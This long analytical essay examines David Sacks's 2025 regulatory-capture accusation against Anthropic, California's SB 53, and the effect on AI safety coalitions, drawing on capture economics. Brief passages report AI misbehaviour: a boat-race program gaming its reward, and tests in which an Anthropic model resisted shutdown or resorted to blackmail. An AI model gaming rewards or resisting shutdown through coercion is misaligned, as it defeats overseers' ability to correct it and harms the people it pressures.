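# How the 2025 regulatory-capture accusation against Anthropic affected AI safety advocacy coalitions

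## The October 2025 accusation and the dispute around it

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency, accused the AI company Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means steering regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry it covers. Sacks was claiming that Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI to get rules that suit Anthropic and hurt startups. He also blamed the company for a wave of AI bills in the American states. Nonprofits that worry about severe harm from AI had also campaigned for some of those bills, as had state legislators, labor groups and child-safety groups with their own reasons. If Sacks was right, these supporters had been lobbying on Anthropic's behalf, knowingly or not.

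### The parties

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is one of a few frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its head of policy, Jack Clark, worked at OpenAI before they co-founded Anthropic. They say that the technology they sell could go badly wrong. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) put the company's revenue at a rate of $7 billion a year, up from $1 billion nine months earlier. Axios' *New AI battle* raised the question of hypocrisy, since the company professes fear of AI while it raises and spends billions to advance it.

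The safety advocacy groups are much smaller. Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Safety are among the best known, and they campaign for laws against severe AI risks. They seldom campaign alone, and their coalition partners often agree with them on little beyond the text of a bill. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* describes how a 2024 California safety bill came to include a public computing cluster for academics. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that wants AI's benefits spread widely, proposed the cluster, and someone struck a deal to combine its proposals with those of the safety campaigners. Elon Musk, who opposes progressive regulation, also endorsed the bill.

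Sacks came to the White House from Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded. His colleague Sriram Krishnan, the senior policy adviser on AI, had worked for years at large technology companies before becoming a general partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to a hostile profile in Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). In June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the two men as key architects of the administration's AI agenda. By then Sacks had stepped back from day-to-day work and Krishnan was preparing to leave.

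### The fight over state laws

The accusation arose from a dispute over who may make rules for AI. Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called preemption. The federal law can set a national standard in place of the state laws, or it can remove them without replacing them. Many people who would accept a national standard regard removing state laws without a replacement as deregulation.

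In May 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed an amendment to the budget package known as the One Big Beautiful Bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The White House supported this moratorium and argued that fifty sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation. Anthropic lobbied against it and, Axios reported, called it "too blunt".

Many others also opposed the moratorium. *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that it failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support. She wanted states to stay free to protect their citizens until Congress passed her children's online safety bill and a privacy law, a reason that had little to do with frontier labs. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1.

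Meanwhile, California was writing SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and convened a working group of academics and industry experts to recommend a better approach. SB 53 grew out of the group's report. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it exempts smaller firms. The California Assembly analysis called the bill much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September, saying that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would advance before Washington reached a consensus.

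The endorsement made Anthropic conspicuous because no other major lab backed the bill, as Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Two days after the endorsement, Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that the White House saw SB 53 as another reason to push through a federal block on state AI laws. Newsom signed the bill later that month. Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025) credited a year of work to align policymakers, technology leaders and safety advocates. It also suggested that the law could become a blueprint for the rest of the country, which supporters would take as praise but people who wanted preemption could take as a warning.

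Sacks's own view of SB 53 is less clear. In *AI #138 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, says Sacks had praised the bill only a week before the accusation as a good candidate for a national framework. The post is fiercely hostile to Sacks, but if it is accurate on this point, he had little objection to what SB 53 required of companies and objected to states writing such laws at all.

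The push for preemption soon resumed. The NYU Stern center dated reports of a new White House plan to 19 November. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws, and Krishnan defended it on television the next day. According to New India Abroad's *White House will work with Congress on single framework for AI*, he said companies should not have to deal with more than 1,000 state regulations and the administration would work with Congress on a single framework. The accusation therefore came between a failed attempt at preemption and a new one. Whatever Sacks intended, a claim that discredited supporters of state AI laws was useful to opponents of those laws.

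### The exchange of 13 to 21 October

The suspicion predated the post. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush their future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Sacks had also spoken of a "doomer industrial complex" before an essay provoked him in October.

On 13 October, Clark (2025) published "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" in *Import AI 431*. He had first given it as a speech at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. It opens with a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark argued, people turn on the light and find a real creature, while others spend large sums to persuade them that it is only clothes. He called himself an optimist, meaning that he expects the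 technology to go very far, but he was also "deeply afraid". One reason was that AI systems can pursue goals their makers didn't intend. In 2016 he and Amodei had written about a program that was supposed to win a boat race but instead drove in circles, repeatedly setting its boat on fire, because that earned more points. His other reasons were that Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of awareness of its own situation and that AI had begun to write useful parts of the code for its successors.

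Mowshowitz's description of Clark's essay as a plea for conversation slightly understates its call for regulation. Most of the essay's last part does ask AI companies to listen to labor groups, religious leaders and the public. But Clark also urged people to "force" companies like his to share economic data, monitor harm to children and publish details about misaligned systems, and he wanted a transparency regime in place before a crisis arrived. He also observed that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", a line that a suspicious reader could cite in support of the regulatory-capture accusation. Still, Clark named no bill, and the duties he described would fall on Anthropic itself.

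Some of the coverage made Clark sound more combative than he was. eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* quoted him as writing in the essay that many people are "pretending that AI cannot threaten humanity", but he did not write those words. They match the paraphrase in Axios.

Sacks replied on X on Tuesday 14 October. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes both sentences of his accusation. In the first, he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. In the second, he claimed it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". These are separate claims, because a company's sincerity doesn't determine how much influence it has in the state capitals.

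Clark's public answer was conciliatory. In a thread that thezvi reproduces, he said that Anthropic's work with startups had shaped its views on regulation, that simple rules with a threshold to protect small firms would help everyone, and that transparency is "best handled federally". He compared transparency to the labels on food and medicine. He said Anthropic had supported SB 53 because it was light and would produce evidence for later federal rules, and he offered to work with Sacks and his team. He was somewhat sharper with Bloomberg, calling the attack perplexing and, according to eWeek, asking what federal rules Sacks had proposed.

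On 15 October, Lee's (2025) Bloomberg column, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, described the post as the latest expression of a frustration that had been building for months. Sacks denied that the administration was targeting anyone and noted that the White House had just approved Claude for government use. He said Anthropic's government affairs and media strategy had been to "position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration" (Axios, *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, 2025).

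Sacks supported this with a list of offenses, which comes from *As Anthropic tries to maintain up with OpenAI*, a garbled repost of a CNBC article, so the details may be unreliable. He complained that Amodei had likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", and that Anthropic had opposed the moratorium and the administration's Middle East policy in opinion articles. Other reporting supports the general grievance. Nolan also mentions the warlord remark. Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president, and Varnham O'Regan, in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*, found that the company's hiring of several former Biden staffers had annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI.

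None of this shows that Anthropic had captured a regulator. The list concerned loyalty, and with it Sacks shifted the argument from economics to party politics. That shift may have been the more dangerous part for the company's allies. The moratorium had failed because almost all Republicans voted against it, and a safety group that wanted those votes again had good reason to avoid a partisan label.

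In his statement, published on 21 October, Amodei wrote of "inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policy positions without naming Sacks. He spent much of it listing ways Anthropic had cooperated with the administration, including a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, Claude for federal agencies for $1, public praise for Trump's AI Action Plan, and former Trump officials on an advisory council. He described the moratorium as a "single proposed amendment" that Anthropic had disagreed with, and pointed to the 99–1 vote. On SB 53, he repeated that Congress was too slow and that the law exempted smaller companies, and added that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He argued that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic customers. He closed by quoting Vance with approval.

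Readers interpreted the statement differently. Axios judged that Anthropic had kept to its existing positions, though under pressure to do damage control. 404 Media presented the statement as appeasement in its headline, *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke*. The statement says little about advocates. When Amodei defends Anthropic's stand on the moratorium, he mentions its allies once, in a parenthesis, as "many other organizations". He and Clark both defended the company by stressing that SB 53 was modest and that they would much prefer a federal standard. Groups that had fought for the right of states to legislate could not simply use the same defense, because a federal standard might well preempt state laws.

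### From one company to a movement

In the same week, Krishnan shared one of Sacks's posts and added a long argument that criticized far more people than Sacks had, which made it difficult for advocates to treat the dispute as Anthropic's problem alone. He wrote of an "AI safety industrial complex" and, as Nolan reports, accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through their influence in California. He portrayed the safety lobby as a traditional ally of the left, angry at its loss of influence and credibility.

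The point about California has some merit. Most of the leading American labs have their headquarters there, and a developer that writes a safety framework to satisfy California is unlikely to write a different one for Texas, so a state law on frontier models can work much like a national one. But the word "sneak" is questionable, because supporters of SB 53 talked openly about its value as a blueprint.

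Krishnan then asked the safety organizations, in remarks thezvi quotes at length, how many of their employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10 percent and how often they talked to people who use or sell AI in ordinary life. He also asked why most forecasters of AI progress took money from funders such as Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out where charity does the most good. He said that policy work was hard to trust when it had an ideology behind it. But Open Philanthropy had also given $863,143 for work by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist whom Krishnan had recommended as an outside voice that safety groups should hear.

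Sacks described a company that exploits fear for profit, while Krishnan described people who believe too firmly in the danger and listen to too few people who disagree. These charges conflict, because people who sincerely believe in the danger are not faking concern for profit. In a legislature, though, the charges reinforce each other, because each gives lawmakers a reason to discount the same bill.

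The two criticisms also call for different answers. A safety group could answer Sacks's charge by showing that it takes no money from Anthropic and often disagrees with it. That would not answer Krishnan, who was complaining about the group's own funders, staff and ways of thinking.

### How allies could respond

Broadly, advocates and legislators who had worked for the same laws could defend Anthropic, distance themselves from it, change their message, or say nothing. Silence is the hardest response to interpret, because most organizations do not answer most posts on X.

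Defending Anthropic means vouching for its motives or its conduct. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, did this within days when he wrote that nobody would publish an essay as strange as Clark's without believing it. Someone who says that SB 53 is a good law, or that states should keep the power to legislate, is defending a policy that Anthropic happens to support rather than the company itself, even in reply to Sacks. The speaker's own interests also matter. The investor Reid Hoffman praised Anthropic that week, but his venture firm held a stake in it, so his praise doesn't show what the nonprofits thought.

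Advocates distancing themselves from Anthropic would publicly claim independence, refuse the company's money or help, or openly criticize it. Criticism is hard to interpret, though, because safety advocates were criticizing Anthropic before Sacks did, and for nearly opposite reasons. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), the commentator Liron Shapira grants that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried and holds it against them, because by building AI anyway they make it seem acceptable for everyone else to build it. Holly Elmore of PauseAI, a group that wants frontier development to stop, was arguing at about the same time that every employee of a frontier lab should quit. Both had reasons that did not depend on the White House's accusation. Criticism of Anthropic after 14 October is therefore evidence that the accusation had an effect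 only if the critic refers to it, had previously been friendly to the company, or starts to stress independence in settings where it had not come up before.

A change in message is even harder to detect. A group might give new reasons for the same bills, such as by talking less about catastrophe and more about children or jobs, or by putting the protection of startups first. It might also concede a point to its critics, as Ó hÉigeartaigh also did. After reading Krishnan, he allowed that parts of the safety field had relied too heavily on forecasts with very short timelines and very high estimates of doom, that its forecasting had not always drawn on a wide range of expertise, and that it had lobbied the previous administration with some success. The link is easy to see in his case because he named what he was answering. Most shifts in emphasis come without such an explanation, and in October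 2025 they had other possible causes. That month Newsom signed one bill on chatbots and children and vetoed a stronger one, after industry groups bought dozens of advertisements against it. An advocate who began to talk more about children that autumn may have been responding to Sacks or just to the news from California.

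## What regulatory capture means, and whether the accusation fits

Economists have argued about regulatory capture for more than fifty years, and most people who use the term in politics mean something looser. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now associate the article with the idea.

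Stigler began with the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has. An industry could ask the state for cash, but the money would attract new firms that would share it. A barrier to new firms is worth more to the industry, so Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938. Sacks seems to have had this kind of capture in mind, with Anthropic as the established firm and startups as the newcomers.

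### Capture and its neighbors

Stigler was relaxed about evidence. He thought that one could work out what a rule was for by looking at who gained from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that every rule makes somebody better off, so a search for winners always succeeds. They count a regulation as captured only if the industry, by its own intent and action, has consistently or repeatedly turned it away from the public interest and towards itself. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

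1. Give an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry meant to bring about the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Neither a motive nor a benefit is enough to show capture. Carpenter and Moss concede that such a strict standard will exclude some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, their closing chapter in the same book, gives an example from 1927, when the Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the broadcast spectrum. Historians commonly blame established broadcasters who wanted to keep competitors off the air, but there is essentially no evidence that the broadcasters applied improper pressure, and listeners and radio manufacturers wanted the same decision.

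Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it weak when a rule's benefits still make it worth having despite its costs and the damage from industry influence, and strong when they don't. Only strong capture is a reason to scrap the rule. So even someone who proved that Anthropic had skewed a state law in its own favor would need another argument to conclude that the state should not have the law.

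Ordinary lobbying falls well short of regulatory capture. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly triple the previous quarter. This shows that the company lobbied more, but not what policies it sought or whether its lobbying harmed the public.

A company can also hurt its competitors without regulatory capture. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. When each unit costs the small firms more to make, they make fewer units and the price goes up. The dominant firm profits if the price rises by more than its own average cost. It doesn't have to sell at a loss or drive anyone out of business. Exclusive contracts, advertising races and regulation can all raise rivals' costs. A compulsory product standard, for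 example, may shut out rivals while being "virtually costless" to the firm that wanted it. The public may still be better off with the standard, in which case the firm has gained an advantage without capturing the regulation.

The economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, described a third pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists campaign for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support the same laws because they sell more when the bars are shut. The Baptists need not know that the bootleggers exist. Having both kinds of supporters does not show whether a rule is good.

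### The accusation as an argument

Sacks wrote two sentences, so the reasoning has to be reconstructed. It seems to run:

1. Anthropic's warnings about AI are insincere, or at least strategic.
2. Anthropic is principally responsible for the state AI bills.
3. Those bills burden startups.
4. Anthropic gains from the burden.

These premises don't yet establish capture, because they don't include the claim that the public loses. A rule might burden startups, please Anthropic and still prevent enough harm to be worth having. Sacks presumably thinks the damage to startups outweighs whatever the bills achieve. That is a respectable view, but he would need to argue for it separately.

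He accused Anthropic of running a capture *strategy*, so it is fair to read him as alleging an attempt, which could fail. When he posted, SB 53 was two weeks old and had not taken effect, so nobody could have shown a repeated distortion of policy. On this reading, he doesn't need to prove much about outcomes, but he does need to prove intent, which is the hardest part to establish.

### Whether the warnings are strategic

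Many people with no stake in Anthropic give similar warnings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) draws on the International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts from 30 countries helped write, and on a statement about the risk of extinction from AI that several hundred experts signed. Anthropic's warnings also include embarrassing facts about its own products. In an interview with KQED on the day Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Amodei mentioned tests in which the company's newest model had resisted shutdown or resorted to blackmail.

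A skeptic could reasonably reply that calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and that a sincere belief can serve a company's interests. Someone who is truly afraid of AI may still think first of rules his company already follows. Five weeks before Sacks's post, Amodei told KQED that Anthropic didn't want to "even just be accused of stifling competition", so he had certainly thought about appearances. The remark alone doesn't show whether he was being prudent or had a guilty conscience.

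But the skeptic has now changed the premise. Carpenter and Moss require a firm to push *knowingly* against the public interest, and someone who has talked himself into a convenient belief doesn't do that knowingly. The nearest thing in their book is cultural capture, in which regulators absorb an industry's outlook until they can hardly imagine another. Even there, they want evidence that firms deliberately shaped opinion for private benefit and that the public suffered. The strong version of the premise, that Anthropic doesn't believe its warnings, is improbable. The weak version, that Anthropic thinks about how its warnings will affect policy, is true of any company with a policy team and does little to support Sacks's accusation.

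### Who wrote the bills

Of the four premises, "principally responsible" is the easiest to check and has the weakest support. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, authored both SB 1047 and SB 53. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that bring it to a legislator or organize support for it. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, lists three sponsors for SB 53: Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic isn't among them. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill on frontier models.

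The dates also weaken Sacks's accusation, though less than they first seem to. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025 and that the Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May, more than three months before Anthropic endorsed it. But the bill that later caused the argument included transparency duties that Wiener added in the summer, after Newsom's working group had published its final report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The more relevant vote came in July, when the Assembly's privacy committee approved the expanded bill 10–0, still almost two months before Anthropic's endorsement.

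A company can influence a bill without writing it. KQED thought Anthropic's support could help pass the bill and might help persuade Newsom. Amodei said the company had also proposed an early form of the exemption for small firms. Anthropic clearly contributed to SB 53. But Sacks blamed it for a "frenzy" across the states, which a late endorsement and some drafting ideas for one California law can't explain.

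The bill's opponents left a clearer mark on its text. The Assembly committee lists the changes that legislators made to address their concerns. Among other things, the legislators:

- dropped independent audits, which an earlier California Assembly analysis had put off until 2030 so that an auditing industry could grow;
- raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million;
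- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms weaken rules that serve the public. They think it is now a more plausible worry than the barriers to entry that troubled Stigler, and they mention federal preemption of state laws as a favorite device of officials under George W. Bush. Their tests therefore apply equally to companies that wanted SB 53 softened or preempted. As with Anthropic, showing that those companies had a motive and benefited would not prove capture.

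Anthropic also has a record on SB 1047, a far more demanding bill. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. A new state board would have issued guidance and updated the bill's scope. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30 percent for repeat offenses.

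Anthropic saw merit in the bill but wanted it changed, so Gizmodo's statement that the company opposed it is too simple. Clark called the bill "a promising first step", and Amodei told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" because it thought the central idea was good but feared that precise testing requirements would soon go out of date. Anthropic asked for amendments in July 2024. After Wiener made some of them, Amodei wrote to Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it.

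This counts against Sacks's accusation. If Anthropic had wanted regulation to keep competitors out, it could have backed the stricter rules proposed in 2024, but it asked for weaker ones. Sacks could reply that Anthropic would have had to follow those rules too, and that a self-interested firm prefers rules that cost it little and its competitors a lot. SB 53 might fit that description. The reply is fair up to a point, but it depends heavily on which companies SB 53 covers.

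### Which companies SB 53 covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which has two thresholds. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained, or has begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

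| Company | Model above 10^26 operations? | Revenue above $500 million? | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with $40 million in revenue, building on another company's model | No | No | None |
| Startup with $40 million in revenue and a frontier model of its own | Yes | No | Short report with each new model; incident reports; whistleblower protections |
| Retailer with $10 billion in revenue and no frontier model | No | Yes | None |
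| Anthropic | Almost certainly | Yes | All of these, plus a published safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments |

Most AI startups belong in the first row because they rent access to a model or adapt one that someone else released. Adapting a frontier model doesn't make a startup a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing the company itself has used.

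A startup can fall in the second row if investors pay for an enormous training run before it has many customers, though this is unusual. Its report has to include the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. The startup has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to report an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It doesn't have to write a safety framework. If a richer company controls the startup, though, that company's revenue counts towards the $500 million.

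The retailer's wealth is irrelevant because it has trained no frontier model. Anthropic doesn't publish how much computing it uses, but nobody in the dispute doubted that the law would apply to it. Its revenue was clearly high enough. When SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the relevant revenue was from 2025, and Anthropic's annualized revenue was already twice the threshold at the start of that year.

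So the premise about startups doesn't hold for the one state law that Anthropic had conspicuously backed. Sacks could reply that startups are harmed indirectly if the large labs delay models that startups depend on or pass on their compliance costs. That is a small worry under SB 53, because the law requires disclosure but lets a developer release a model without anyone's permission. He could also point to other state bills that apply to small firms, and there may well be some. But he would need to show that Anthropic was behind those bills, and the case for that is weaker than it is in California.

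Wiener's office quotes several startup founders who liked SB 53, including Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit and Steve Newman, who has co-founded eight companies. Legislators' press releases don't quote critics, so this shows only that startups disagreed among themselves. The exemption for small firms isn't strong evidence of Anthropic's good intentions either. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government set oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners were allowed 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent. So legislators would probably have insisted on exempting startups regardless of what Anthropic proposed.

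### What Anthropic could still gain

Sacks's accusation would be stronger if it concerned large rivals instead of startups. Amodei told KQED that the safety testing and disclosure in SB 53 was "something that Anthropic actually already does". A rule that requires what a company already does costs that company almost nothing, while a large rival with laxer practices has to spend money to comply. This is very close to the compulsory standard that Salop and Scheffman describe, with a careless frontier lab as the victim.

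SB 53 probably gives Anthropic only a small advantage. Wiener's office says the law turns voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into legal requirements, and the legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks, though not all of them did so consistently. Anthropic's main competitors were therefore close to complying. If the law burdens only large companies that promised to publish their safety plans and didn't, it doesn't seem to harm the public.

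The accusation is stronger when it rests on fixed costs, because writing a safety framework takes about as much work for a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue as for one with $7 billion. If compliance cost $5 million a year, to use an illustrative figure, the smaller company would pay 1 percent of its revenue and the larger one about 0.07 percent. A startup with $40 million in revenue would pay 12.5 percent, but the threshold exempts it. Salop and Scheffman's basic mechanism works through the cost of each additional unit, and Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, observe that the earlier theory concentrated on such variable costs. A framework adds little or nothing to the cost of serving one more customer, so it can do harm only if the total cost is large enough to drive a company out or stop one from entering. That is hard to believe of a company with half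 a billion dollars in revenue.

Useful rules often burden small firms more than large ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory. Big drug companies handle the cost of proving that medicines are safe and effective far better than small innovators do, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit. Peltzman acknowledges that such rules may still do good on balance. A heavier burden on small firms is therefore not enough to show capture, since the requirement to test medicines has the same effect.

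The accuser could also argue that a light law can grow heavier, and that a company that helped write the first version is well placed to help write the second. SB 53 leaves room for this. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, after hearing from industry among others. The legislature also found that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be needed. And as computing gets cheaper, the threshold of 10^26 operations will cover smaller companies if nobody changes it.

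On the other hand, the department can only advise on the definitions, and the law directs it to keep them aimed at frontier developers, and only "well-resourced" ones for the heaviest duties. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the law's scope by regulation, but legislators removed that power. Most importantly, SB 53 contains nothing like the permits that kept new airlines out of the market. A law that required developers to get official approval to train or release a model would be a different matter, and Anthropic's 2026 draft federal bill reopened the question.

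The last possibility is that California based SB 53 on Anthropic's own practices. Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that the details of a rule matter more than its aim. His main example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal welcomed the requirement, and so did most environmental groups. Yandle advises suspicion when a rule prescribes a particular technology instead of a result, or when it treats existing firms more gently than new ones. SB 53 does neither. According to the Assembly committee, it sets no particular standards for the disclosures, so each developer describes its own methods, and established labs get no exemption. The law does ask developers to explain how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices". If Anthropic's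 practices became the consensus, later rules might closely match what Anthropic already does, but that would be an objection to those rules.

A modest version of the accusation still holds. Anthropic backed a law that cost it little, may have cost some large competitors more, and gave it a say in what came next. It had a motive and took action. But Sacks lacked evidence that the public was worse off or that Anthropic intended it to be, and without that evidence he had only described a company lobbying for a rule it found acceptable.

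### Why advocates are exposed anyway

Groups such as Encode could know all of this and still be open to the accusation. In Yandle's model, the Baptists are useful to the bootleggers because they are sincere. Nobody would pass a Sunday closing law to enrich bootleggers, so the bootleggers need someone else to make the moral case. Yandle argued in 1999 that neither moral appeals nor campaign money alone can get a regulation passed. An advocate who proves she is sincere therefore hasn't rebutted the accusation, because the model already assumes that the Baptists are sincere.

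Even if a safety group is independent of Anthropic, its testimony will still help the company if the company profits from the bill. The help continues after the bill passes. Yandle notes that "bootleggers", who profit from a regulation, can rely on "Baptists", who support it on moral grounds, to watch over enforcement. SB 53 makes companies publish their safety frameworks so that outsiders can read them, and safety groups are the outsiders most likely to do so. Whenever they catch another lab breaking its promises, they unintentionally help Anthropic.

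In one way the AI case is worse for advocates than Yandle's original example. His bootleggers mostly keep out of sight, whereas Anthropic described the dangers in much the same terms as the safety groups and stood next to them in public. The Assembly committee listed civil society, labor, AI safety groups and Anthropic in the same sentence as supporters of the bill. Wiener told KQED that it can be hard to predict what position AI companies will take on safety, and added, "Never Anthropic." Yandle saw something similar in the debate over the Kyoto climate agreement, where corn growers defended their ethanol subsidy as a remedy for global warming. He described them as bootleggers "in Baptist costumes". When a company and safety groups make the same case, a legislator who distrusts the company has trouble telling which supporters are sincere and may discount them all.

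The model applies just as easily to the other side. Gizmodo notes that Sacks's venture firm, Craft Ventures, had backed a $22 million funding round for an AI startup that July, although Sacks and the firm say they have sold many of their AI holdings. Investors in startups may profit when states don't regulate, and people who sincerely believe in free enterprise supply the moral case. Pointing out such motives refutes neither Sacks nor the safety groups. But nearly every law has both self-interested and sincere supporters, so a critic can nearly always find a bootlegger. This suggests why the accusation was easy to make and why others could repeat it in 2026 without new evidence.

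Advocates had one reply that didn't depend on anyone's motives, which was that three nonprofits had sponsored SB 53 and a committee had approved its main provisions before Anthropic endorsed it. That reply doesn't defend Anthropic, and an advocate who valued the company's help might have hesitated to put it in those terms.

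## Who defended Anthropic, and what they were defending

After Sacks's post, some people vouched for Anthropic's motives, while others defended SB 53, which could be a sensible law whatever Anthropic hoped to get out of it. A different argument, that nonprofits should be able to campaign for a law without a powerful opponent punishing them for it, came up constantly in October 2025 over OpenAI, which had subpoenaed several nonprofits that criticized it. That argument rarely came up over Anthropic that month, because Sacks had attacked the company only in words.

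A person can accept one of these defenses and reject the others. Someone at PauseAI might want SB 53 enforced and Anthropic shut down. A libertarian who thinks SB 53 is a bad law can still object when a company demands the private messages of people who campaigned for it. Counting everyone who made one of these defenses that autumn as a supporter of Anthropic will overstate how many people trusted the company.

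### Vouching for the company

Many of the early replies to Sacks came from individuals and were about Anthropic's sincerity. Among those thezvi collected, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that Anthropic's people were obviously sincere, and the policy analyst Samuel Hammond asked whether Sacks had considered that Clark meant what he wrote. Three days after the accusation, Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, drew on years of listening to corporate spin and judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He thought Sacks's version was convenient for the White House and some of Anthropic's competitors.

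Roon's remark carries more weight than most because he works for a competitor and had nothing obvious to gain by it. But people who know Clark could testify only about him. They could not say how much influence Anthropic had over legislators in Sacramento or Albany, which was the other half of Sacks's allegation.

Not everyone who disliked the accusation defended Anthropic. 404 Media mocked Clark's essay as self-serving science fiction and said that many of the AI industry's harshest critics would agree with Sacks about the fear-mongering. It objected that Sacks and Musk were badly placed to make the argument, since they had found a better way to bend AI policy towards their own interests by working for the president. Rob Miles, a YouTuber who makes videos about AI safety, offered qualified support. In the debate with Shapira that Albergotti describes, he conceded that Anthropic was well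 positioned to handle the safety problem, but he wanted it to take a different approach to government and thought it would be better if nobody were working towards superintelligence. That last view sits uneasily with Anthropic's business, which involves raising billions of dollars to build more powerful models.

The most prominent person to vouch for Anthropic was Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor. On 20 October he called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said it was trying to deploy AI thoughtfully and safely. He said the same of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, so his praise did little to set Anthropic apart from the rest of the industry. He contrasted all four companies with labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist", an apparent jab at Musk's xAI. According to Nolan, Hoffman disclosed that Greylock, the venture firm where he is a partner, had invested in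 Anthropic.

Hoffman had money in the company he was publicly praising, which someone alleging regulatory capture could have used against him. Yet in the replies that Nolan and 404 Media quote, Sacks did not mention the investment and instead attacked Hoffman's politics. He called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump" (lawfare is the use of lawsuits as a political weapon) and said that this was all anyone needed to know. Musk, who had endorsed the much stricter SB 1047 a year earlier, added "Indeed". Hoffman answered that Sacks plainly hadn't read his post and offered to talk when Sacks was ready for a professional conversation.

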